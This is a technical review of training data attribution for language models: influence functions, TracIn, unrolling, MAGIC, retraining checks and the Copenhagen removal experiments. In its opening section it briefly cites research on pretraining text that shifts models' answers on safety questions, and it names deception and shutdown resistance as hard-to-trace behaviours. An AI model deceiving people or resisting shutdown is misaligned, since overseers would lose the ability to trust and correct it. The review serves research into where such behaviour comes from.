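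Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Their error bars reflect changes in the wording and order of the questions, not differences between training runs. A 36-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but a 6-point gap could be. The questions also measure which of two actions a small model picks, and that choice may be a poor guide to what a more capable model would do when it can act.

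### How much is known about pretraining documents

Of these studies, only *IF-GUIDE* used attribution to choose pretraining text and then retrained a model to see whether a safety-relevant behaviour changed. The models it trained from scratch had at most about a billion parameters, and its corpus was about one six-thousandth the size of Dolma 3. Toxic language is also an easy case because a classifier can often recognize it from a few words, whereas deception and resistance to shutdown have no characteristic vocabulary.

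Almost all the work on the larger models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, concerns fine-tuning and preference data. The exception is Tice and colleagues' experiment, which shows that a whole category of pretraining text can affect a model's behaviour but doesn't identify which documents in it are responsible. There is good evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's choices on safety questions, but almost none that anyone can identify the responsible documents for a model of useful size.

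Tice and colleagues have released their models and data, and suggest attribution as a next step. Their aligned documents would make a good test of attribution methods, because retraining has already shown that adding them changes the models' answers. A method that works should rank these documents near the top.

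## Following influence through the training run

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. An influence function computed at the final model can't account for when the model saw a document. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that such a function gives two copies of a document the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end.

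The final gradients can also fail to show what a model learned early. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.99 during training, that gradient shrinks about 99-fold, even for the document that contributed most to that rise. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) saw a related effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. A single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the scores for the whole run better than the last checkpoint did.

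### Two training steps, in both orders

Suppose a model is a single number θ that starts at 0, and its loss on a data point z is ½(θ − z)². Training uses the data points 2 and 10 once each, with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway towards the data point. If the 10 comes first, θ goes from 0 to 5 and then back to 3.5. If the 2 comes first, θ goes from 0 to 1 and then to 5.5. Without the 10, θ ends at 1 either way. The 10 therefore shifted the final value by 4.5 when it came last, but only by 2.5 when it came first, because the later step on the 2 halved its initial shift of 5.

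The query is the number 12. The table compares the true effect of removing the 10 with the estimates of four methods, whose formulas follow.

| | 10 first, then 2 | 2 first, then 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of θ | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| True rise in query loss without the 10 | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| Influence function at the final model | 27.6 | 14.6 |
| TracIn, using every step | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | 47.5 | 39.4 |
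| Full unrolling | 21.3 | 29.3 |

Only full unrolling gives the higher score to the order in which the 10 mattered more. The influence function fails because the model ends further from the 10 when it saw the 10 first, which makes the final gradient larger. In a language model, later documents often repeat an early fact rather than contradict it, and then the final gradient is small. In both cases, the size of the gradient is a poor measure of how the document affected the model. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley fail because they measure how much the loss fell at the moment of training and ignore how later steps changed that gain.

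### Adding up gradient products

TracIn starts from the fact that the query's loss changes a little at every step. It credits each change to the documents in that step's batch. Doing this exactly would mean revisiting every step, so Garima and colleagues use saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ),

where ηᵢ is the learning rate around checkpoint i. The formula assumes that training visits every document once between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. That is reasonable for an image classifier that goes through its data hundreds of times. A language model often sees a document only once in the whole run, so the formula also gives the document credit at checkpoints from before the model had seen it.

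The checkpoint version gives identical documents identical scores, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes, while the exact version almost certainly would not. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, because another run would process the documents in a different order. They are right about the training procedure in general, but not about one particular model.

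In-Run Data Shapley computes its scores while training is under way. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid the 2^N training runs of the ordinary Shapley value by dividing up the change in loss separately at each step. If B is the batch and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss, a document's share of the fall in loss at one step is approximately

η ∇L(z) · ∇L(q) − (η²/2) ∇L(z)ᵀ H_q Σ_{j in B} ∇L(j).

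The first term alone is the same as exact TracIn. The second lowers a document's share when other documents in the batch push the model the same way, so near-copies split the credit. A document's score is the sum of its shares over all the steps that used it.

The method needs little extra computation because, as in K-FAC, an example's gradient in a simple layer is the product of its input activations a and its output gradient s. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

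(a₁ · a₂) × (s₁ · s₂),

and training computes all four quantities anyway. The software never has to build a full gradient for each document. With only the first term, training took about as long as usual, and with both terms about twice as long.

The researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on the Pile. When the query was a mathematical text, general web pages helped briefly at the start of training, then had a negative effect that faded to zero, while arXiv papers contributed far more than their share. The researchers also scored a subset of about 10 billion tokens against the Pile's validation text and found that about 16% of the subset had negative scores. A new model trained without the negatively scored text reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The result supports the scores for a large group of documents, but not for any single document.

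The main drawback is that the queries have to exist before training starts, so the method can't directly trace a strange answer that a user reports a year later. For such cases, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from checkpoints, which brings back TracIn's problem with timing.

### Unrolling the run in segments

Unrolling accounts for the later steps. Under plain gradient descent, removing document z from step t shifts the final parameters by approximately

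η_t (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t),

where T is the number of steps, H_k is the Hessian of the batch at step k, and I is the identity matrix. Each bracket describes how one later step shrinks or changes the shift. In the two-step example, the only bracket is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is why half the effect of the 10 disappeared. Multiplying the shift by the query's final gradient gives the influence score.

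Wang, Song and colleagues turn this into a vector for each training document, which they can compare with any later query. Under their formula, an early page about quantum computing loses influence if many similar pages follow it, and keeps more if it remains one of the few on the subject. They recorded compressed gradients at every step while training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1% of the Pile. Influence on the final loss was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. In a separate test, choosing better data only in the early and late periods helped about as much as choosing it throughout.

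Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the records that unrolling needs. Their method, SOURCE, replaces the changing gradients, curvature and learning rate in each segment of the run with averages from a few checkpoints. Consider one direction in which the average curvature is σ, and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. Apart from a factor of 1/N, the segment creates a shift of

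r = g (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ,

where g is the document's average gradient in that direction. A shift from an earlier segment survives with a factor of S = e^(−ηKσ). For three segments, the final shift is

(1/N) (S₃ S₂ r₁ + S₃ r₂ + r₃).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a segment of 100 steps, less than 1% of an earlier shift remains where the curvature is 0.5, but 90% remains where it is 0.01. Bao and colleagues' formula for fine-tuning shows the same pattern. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function, and the length of training determines the damping that researchers otherwise choose by hand.

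The researchers tested SOURCE with six checkpoints grouped into three segments, which took about six times as much computation as EK-FAC at one checkpoint. SOURCE doesn't need the exact step at which a document appeared, because it estimates an average over a segment. In nearly all their tests, on models up to the size of GPT-2, it predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. It also did better when the models had trained for only a short time, or on two datasets in sequence. But every method they tested was much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example than the effect of removing a large group.

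### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, replaces the averages with an exact derivative for each training example. It gives every example a weight and treats the entire run as one function from these weights to the query's loss. The software starts with the query's gradient at the last step and works backwards. At each step it loads the batch, the parameters and the optimizer's state, records how the example weights in that batch affected the result, and passes the remaining gradient to the previous step. This computes the derivatives for all examples at once, including the effects of AdamW's running averages.

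Saving the state at every step would take too much space, so the software keeps a few states and recomputes the others as needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced this procedure and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, one of Google's open models, many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the examples. The predicted test losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK were no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, because the method still extrapolates linearly from the original run.

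The obstacle is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. At that rate, the 5,415 queries in Google's study would take as much computation as 16,000 to 27,000 pretraining runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by replaying the run for weighted combinations of queries. One replay for the sum of two queries gives the sum of their scores. With several well-chosen combinations, plus one forward pass through the run for each, they can estimate the separate scores of many more queries. The estimates beat the alternatives they tested on a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, but the savings depend on queries having overlapping influences.

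MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training often doesn't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This makes the scores for later batches usable but leaves the first few hundred batches unscored. Other studies suggest that data at the very start can matter a great deal.

### Where trajectory methods go wrong

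Deng and colleagues tested how accurate unrolling is by removing a training example from one step, repeating the rest of the run, and comparing the actual change in loss with the estimate. They separate the error into three parts. Configuration error occurs when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for example by assuming the wrong optimizer. Algorithm error comes from approximating each step with a straight line. System error comes from rounding and small differences between runs on the same chips, and was small in their tests.

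AdamW makes the first problem hard to fix because removing a document changes the optimizer's running averages and therefore the size of later updates. The researchers' correction, AdamW-influence, starts from the missing gradient and follows its effect through the parameters and both running averages. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects for some of their tests, all on models trained with AdamW.

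| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every setting. The largest relative gain was 500%, for the image classifier, but the correlation there rose only from 0.015 to 0.090.

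Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps bend the path more, and with the number of steps left after the document, because errors accumulate. Deng and colleagues found nearly perfect rankings for examples close to the end of a run and much worse ones for early examples. The method is therefore least accurate for the documents whose effects are hardest to see in the final model. Pretraining also usually uses higher learning rates and far more steps than fine-tuning, and the largest model in these tests had about a billion parameters.

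They also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining. In tests on small image classifiers, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could show which scores to distrust. They recommend looking only a few steps ahead when choosing training data. On handwritten digits, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

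### Progress towards the final parameters

All of these methods need a query. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, replace it with the end point of training. If θ* is the final set of parameters, they define the contribution of a training step as the fall in squared distance to θ*. For a step that changes the parameters by Δ, this is

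‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖².

A step scores highly if it points towards the final parameters and doesn't overshoot. The researchers divide the score among the examples in the batch by treating each one's gradient as a separate part of Δ.

They applied this to 18 training runs from the Pythia and PolyPythia families, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints per run. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled text that the model was trained on during that interval. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most roughly 1% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8–10% did.

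The kind of text that contributed most also changed. In the first half of training, science and computing texts were common among the lowest-scoring 5% of examples. Later, they became more common among the highest-scoring 5%, while books and literature became more common among the lowest-scoring 5%. The pattern was broadly similar across the runs, except in one that other researchers had already identified as faulty.

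To check the approximation, Nishida and colleagues repeated three intervals of the smallest model's training and saved every step. The correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The result for early literature therefore depends on the least accurate part of the method. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but these models were trained with an adaptive optimizer.

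Even an exact score would not show that a model had gained an ability. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes its parameters but none of its outputs. The parameters can therefore change a lot without the model learning anything, and even a small change can alter an important answer. The final parameters also contain the model's mistakes, so text that teaches a false claim can count as progress. And a model may need to learn something early that it later replaces, so a useful training step could move the parameters away from their final values.

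The evidence fits these doubts. Wang, Song and colleagues found that data in the long middle of training had the least influence on the final loss, whereas Nishida and colleagues found that the middle contributed most to movement. The models and amounts of data differed, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but the two measures aren't interchangeable. Nishida and colleagues also didn't consistently find the shift from literature to science when they used TracIn-style scores with held-out text from particular subjects. Matlin and colleagues warn that progress in the parameters doesn't prove that a model has acquired a particular capability. The Nishida study supports further tests of data order, but not a rule that developers should put novels first and science last.

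### Tracing a component inside the model

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies a more specific target, induction heads, and tests its results by changing the training data. Induction heads are parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next. Researchers suspect that these heads help models learn from examples in a prompt.

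The method replaces the query's loss with a measure f of how well the head does this job, and uses only the head's own parameters θ_h:

score(z) = −∇_h f(θ)ᵀ H_h⁻¹ ∇_h L(z, θ).

A positive score means training on z should strengthen the head. The researchers studied Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature and scored every training sequence from the period when the heads formed.

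They then repeated that period of training with the original data order and random seeds. When they blocked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they added extra copies of those sequences, the heads formed sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect. This is stronger evidence than most attribution studies offer, because it tests the chosen data in the original pretraining run.

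The influential text was often worthless to a human reader. It included XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg", all highly repetitive. The researchers had another language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential sequences and write programs to generate more like them. Adding this synthetic text raised the heads' scores at the end of the period by 10% to 16%, depending on the model. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model worked better on the 160-million-parameter model than that model's own patterns did.

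But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers had removed or duplicated the data. They also kept developing when the researchers blocked 95% of the sequences during part of the run. The influential sequences mainly affected when the heads formed. A leave-one-out test that compared only the finished models could have missed this effect almost entirely.

The models' ability to use earlier text rose and fell with the strength of the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support learning from context, although they acknowledge that other factors could be involved, such as repetitive text training other useful parts of the model at the same time. They also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but lacked the resources to retrain them.

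### The records a release has to keep

These methods need more than the corpus and the final weights, which don't necessarily show which documents the model saw, in which batch, or at what learning rate. The methods differ in how much of this information they use.

| Method | Checkpoints | Exact data order | Optimizer state | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, checkpoint version | Several | No | No | No |
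| SOURCE | Several; six in the tests | No, but the stage matters if the data changed between stages | Not for plain gradient descent | No |
| In-Run Data Shapley | None if computed during training | Uses each batch as it comes | No; it treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent | Yes, if training has already finished |
| AdamW-influence | The state at every step, saved or recomputed | Yes | Yes | Only to recover missing states |
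| MAGIC | The starting state and some later ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each query or combination of queries |

Pythia is the most useful release for this work. It provides 154 checkpoints per model, the sequence of training data and the training settings, which is why both Nishida and colleagues and Chen, Luo and Pan used it. PolyPythia adds runs with different random seeds and data orders. The more recent Olmo 3 release has what the checkpoint methods need. Exact unrolling also needs the batch order and the optimizer's running averages, which saved weights don't contain.

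The data order takes up little space. A list identifying every sequence in Pythia's 143,000 batches of 1,024 would have about 146 million entries and take up 1.2 GB at 8 bytes each. Saving the 12-billion-parameter model's weights after every step would take about 6.9 million GB at 4 bytes per parameter, and also saving AdamW's two running averages would triple that. A developer can keep the list, the random seeds and occasional full checkpoints, and recompute the other states when someone needs them.

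## Checking attributions by retraining small models in Copenhagen

Good records of a training run allow more exact attribution scores, but they don't show whether the scores are right. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which takes too much compute to do routinely for a large model. At the 20,000 chip hours that Tice and colleagues needed for each training run, testing 100 documents one at a time would take 2 million chip hours.

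Researchers therefore test attribution methods on models small enough to retrain. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen published what they call the first systematic test of influence functions on pretraining data. They removed the sentences with a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern, trained a new model, and checked that it had lost the corresponding ability. They then checked whether the original model's influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. The scores usually did for some grammatical patterns, but for facts they mostly pointed to other sentences.

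### Predicting the results of many runs

The usual measure of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each subset. The attribution method then has to predict which of these models will have a high loss on the query. Most methods assume that the effect of a group of documents is the sum of their separate effects, so the prediction for subset S is

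g(S) = −Σ_{i in S} I(i),

where I(i) is the influence of document i. The minus sign is there because a document with positive influence lowers the loss. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the order is always right and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

In the one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence estimates for the query 2 were 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and −3.0. There are six ways to keep half the data.

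| Points kept | Fit | Actual query loss | Prediction g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 0.125 | −1.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 6.125 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 3 and 10 | 6.5 | 10.125 | 2.5 |

The predicted order is almost right, so the LDS is 0.90. The sizes of the estimates are wrong, but this doesn't lower the LDS, which uses only the order.

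Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough. Researchers can share these models' results. For his tests on GPT-2, Kim used published losses from 100 models, each fine-tuned on a different half of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. With far more models, a researcher could skip the attribution formula and use regression to find the scores that best predict the losses. Park and colleagues treat this as close to the best possible method by their measure, but it can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

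Random halves are a poor test for repeated information. If a thousand pages contain the same fact, about 500 of them remain in every subset, so every model can learn the fact and the results can't show that the pages matter as a group.

### Random variation between runs

Removing half of the data usually has a visible effect, but the effect of removing one document is much smaller than the random differences between runs. Suppose that removing a document raises the query's loss by 0.001, and that the loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. Removing a thousand such documents together would raise the loss by about 1 if their effects add up, which a single pair of runs would show.

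To measure leave-one-out effects on the smallest GPT-2 model, Li and colleagues, who developed the compression method LoRIF, used the same starting parameters and data order for both runs in each pair. They still averaged over 50 random seeds. Each seed required one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example removed, so measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 runs.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition of influence should include the randomness of training. They treat each run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and compare the distributions produced by training with and without a document. The comparison can use their averages, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

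These measures can rank documents differently. Suppose a query's loss is 2 in every training run that includes a document, but without the document it is 1 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half. The document doesn't change the average loss, but it makes the loss predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted a curve to a small set of points. Removing one point changed the average prediction the most, while removing a neighbouring point changed the average only modestly but made the prediction much less certain. The LDS would miss most of the effect of removing the neighbouring point, because it compares only average outcomes.

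They also reinterpret earlier reports that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. In their words, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method can correctly predict the distribution of results across retraining runs and still correlate poorly with individual runs.

They give influence functions a better justification than the usual derivation, which requires the loss to have a single bowl-shaped minimum. They prove that as training continues with shrinking steps and settles into a local minimum, the result of full unrolling approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a test with a model that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolling and the influence function reached about 90% late in training. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a run long enough to settle. Language model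 developers usually use AdamW and stop early, so the proof gives less support for using influence functions on pretraining.

### What influence functions estimate

Noise is not the only reason that influence scores and retraining disagree. As Bae and colleagues found in 2022, the scores are closer to a small adjustment to the finished model, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the finished parameters, the PBRF finds the θ that minimises

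(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ measures how far the predictions on document i have moved from those of the finished model. The second term pushes up the loss on the removed document z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. λ is the damping constant.

The one-parameter model has a fit of 4, and retraining it without the 10 gives 2. With λ = 1, the PBRF gives 3.14 and the damped influence function gives 3.25, which is close to the PBRF but far from the retrained model. Without damping, the PBRF would also give 2.

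Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from the data for each of five image classifiers. The rank correlation of influence estimates with the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, while their correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. Twenty removals give only a rough estimate of the correlation, but the contrast is clear for all five classifiers. They also trained a two-layer language model, for which the largest source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining was stopping training before the loss reached a minimum.

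The PBRF is a good check on the calculation, but it doesn't show what a new training run would have produced. The Copenhagen researchers tested that more directly by removing many sentences at once and retraining from scratch.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a filter could find in a corpus and that models would probably learn from specific sentences. Four of these properties were grammatical patterns, which they tested with pairs of sentences that differ only in that pattern. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The corpus was English text from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

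They trained two GPT-2 designs, with 125 million and 356 million parameters, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each pattern and corpus size, they trained another model from scratch without the sentences that contained the pattern. The table gives the results for the 5.6-billion-token corpus. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with full corpus | Accuracy after removal |
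|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Wh-islands (limits on moving question words) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Negative polarity items (words such as "anymore") | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |

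Removing the examples worked for three of the patterns, on which the model's accuracy fell to about chance or below. The model still learned the pattern with "there". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in badly formatted text, and that the pattern is easy to learn from the few that remained.

For the attribution test, they used only the sentence pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They searched a random sample of 5 million sentences, which kept the pattern's share of the full corpus, and scored each sentence z by the difference

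I(z, correct sentence) − I(z, incorrect sentence).

Subtracting the second score cancels most of what the two sentences share, such as the boy and the injury, and leaves the part related to the pattern. The next table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences, on average, contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
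| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC, which models the curvature most closely, was best for every pattern. In the versions tested, K-FAC used compressed gradients and TrackStar left out the correction from the optimizer.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the pattern without containing it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". Counting only sentences with the exact pattern therefore understates how relevant the results were.

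In the largest model, 96% of the matches with the exact pattern for reflexives contained the same pronoun as the query, and 99% of those for wh-islands contained the same key word. The model may have learned a general rule, but the top results don't show it. They are what one would expect if influence depended largely on shared words.

### Where keyword search did better

BM25 found the right sentences for reflexives 100% of the time. It matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on the other two patterns.

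We can learn little about attribution from the perfect score. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for that pronoun. The researchers' filter for reflexives also searched for these pronouns, so BM25 was repeating the search that defined the right answers.

The subtraction hurt BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the difference in scores favours any sentence that mentions France, whether or not it mentions Paris. BM25 did worse than the influence methods in this test, but improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by their scores for the correct statement alone. This fits earlier findings that BM25 is good at finding text that states a fact.

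Ranking by the correct sentence alone is also closer to real use, since someone investigating a model's output usually has no matching wrong version. Leaving out the wrong version made little difference to the influence methods for "there", wh-islands and facts, but they did much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. To trace behaviour like these last two, an investigator would first have to write a suitable wrong version.

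### Facts that survived the removal

The factual test used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts such as the capital of Poland. For each fact, the model ranked 5 to 60 possible answers, and the researchers counted the fact as learned only if the right answer came first in all three phrasings. They looked only at facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten sentences. Only 601 facts met this condition in Common Corpus, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts met it.

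For each fact that a model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence in the corpus that named both of the fact's entities. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that entity was mentioned at least 30,000 times in the corpus, because deleting every mention of an entity like France would have changed the corpus too much.

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. According to the published counts, the full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts, and the filtered model still got 398 of them (60%) right, even though it was trained without the sentences that were supposed to teach them.

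Some of these answers may be good guesses. A model can learn that certain answers are common, or infer an answer from related facts, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite studies that found evidence of both. The filter may also have missed unusual names for an entity. Whatever the explanation, sentences that name both entities were not necessary for most of the facts.

The attribution results are consistent with this. For the facts that the filtered models lost, at most 35% of the top ten sentences in Common Corpus and 26% in Wikipedia named both entities. That is still far above chance, since such sentences made up well under 1% of those searched. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one entity and 19% named both. Others expressed the same relation for a different pair, such as the capital of Germany, or contained only a phrase like "capital of".

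About 22% of the top sentences had no proper verb, and most of these were fragments that named one of the entities, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalization, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Normalization keeps long passages from dominating TrackStar's results, but it seems to have introduced a bias toward these short fragments.

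A sentence that names only Paris could matter more to the model than one that states the fact, as TRAK's top-ranked texts did in Park and colleagues' removal test, so it isn't necessarily a wrong result. For rarer entities, though, the Copenhagen researchers removed sentences with one entity and sentences with both in the same run, so they can't tell which kind mattered. They also didn't retrain a model without the highest-scoring sentences, the obvious next experiment.

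### How much the Copenhagen results can bear

The models were tiny by current standards, and all used the GPT-2 design. Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages become more abstract as models grow, so the strong dependence on shared words may not hold for larger models. The influence search covered only about 3% of the sentences in the largest corpus, so it may have missed more influential sentences.

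The researchers used only one random seed, which is a more serious weakness. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters but saw their data in different random orders, and some answers will have changed for that reason alone. On Wikipedia, 261 facts went from right to wrong after the removal, but another 158 went from wrong to right. Removing text can correct some answers by making a wrong alternative less likely. Chance could still explain many of the changes in both directions, in which case some of the 261 facts used to test attribution were not lost because of the removed text.

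The filters were imperfect too. In a manual check of 100 candidate sentences, the wh-island filter found only 62% of the real examples, and only 62% of the sentences it flagged were real examples. Some results counted as wrong for that pattern may therefore have been right, and vice versa.

The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers score a sentence. When they divided each sentence's log-probability by its length, K-FAC's result for reflexives rose from 30% to 46%. Its result for negative polarity items fell from 51% to 28%, but the 28% came from only eight queries, compared with 33 before. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

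If influence scores reflect what a model learned, they should find the pattern more often for queries that depended on the removed text than for other queries. They did in nearly all comparisons, but the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands. For those two patterns, the scores may largely reflect similarity between sentences rather than what the model learned from them.

Reproducing all the reported experiments would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor, so other groups could repeat the work with several seeds.

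### Substitutes for retraining a large model

Results from small models are only indirect evidence about large ones. Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attribution scores for Cohere's 7B and 35B models on the same questions. Researchers checking attributions for a large model need an easier method than retraining it.

| Check | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
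| Retraining a small model | Predicted and actual effects of removing data | The result may not hold for a larger model |
| PBRF | Influence scores and a small adjustment to the finished model | Says little about a new training run |
| Invented facts | Top-ranked documents and those known to state the fact | A supporting document may have had little influence |
| Practical tasks | How well each method's rankings work for a particular job | A method can do well for reasons unrelated to influence |
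| One extra training step | The output before and after one more look at a document | Tests only the end of training, and resembles the calculation it checks |
| Unlearning | The damage from forgetting chosen or random text | Forgetting has side effects, and the ability may return |

The Bergson library, which the Copenhagen researchers used, supports two of these checks. Quirke and colleagues included a tool that calculates the LDS from hundreds of retraining runs. For models too large to retrain that many times, they provide a set of invented facts and measure how often a method finds documents that logically imply the answer.

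Invented facts also let researchers control what makes attribution difficult. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and varies one feature of the corpus at a time: how often it repeats a fact, how many misleading documents it contains, or how many facts there are. According to the paper, a method that better matches noisy retraining results won't necessarily find the right documents.

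*DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, and simple methods that don't use attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on the design of each test, which was Park and colleagues' objection to task-based measures. But for a developer who only wants to filter toxic text, performance on that task matters more than a high LDS.

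### Five kinds of claim

A developer may also want to use attribution to decide what to train the next model on. In their November 2026 paper on steering pretraining, Matlin and colleagues argue that this decision needs different evidence from a claim about the past. They separate five questions.

| Question | Evidence it needs | What the evidence does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated query and a stated change to the data | That the same data will be useful in later training |
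| What might explain the contribution? | A study of the documents' content, wording and structure, including rival explanations | That the model really depends on the pattern a reader sees |
| Does the link predict new results? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | That predicting attribution scores is the same as predicting the effect of new data |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures other abilities | That the explanation was right, or that the change will work elsewhere |
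| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data would be best for the next model |

Researchers don't have to answer these questions in order. A developer can find a change that works without knowing why. The scheme is most useful for spotting when a conclusion goes beyond its evidence. For example, Cohere's finding that documents about slopes rank highly for slope questions bears on the first two questions. It doesn't show that adding more of these documents would improve a model, because nobody trained one to find out.

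### A test against cheaper selectors

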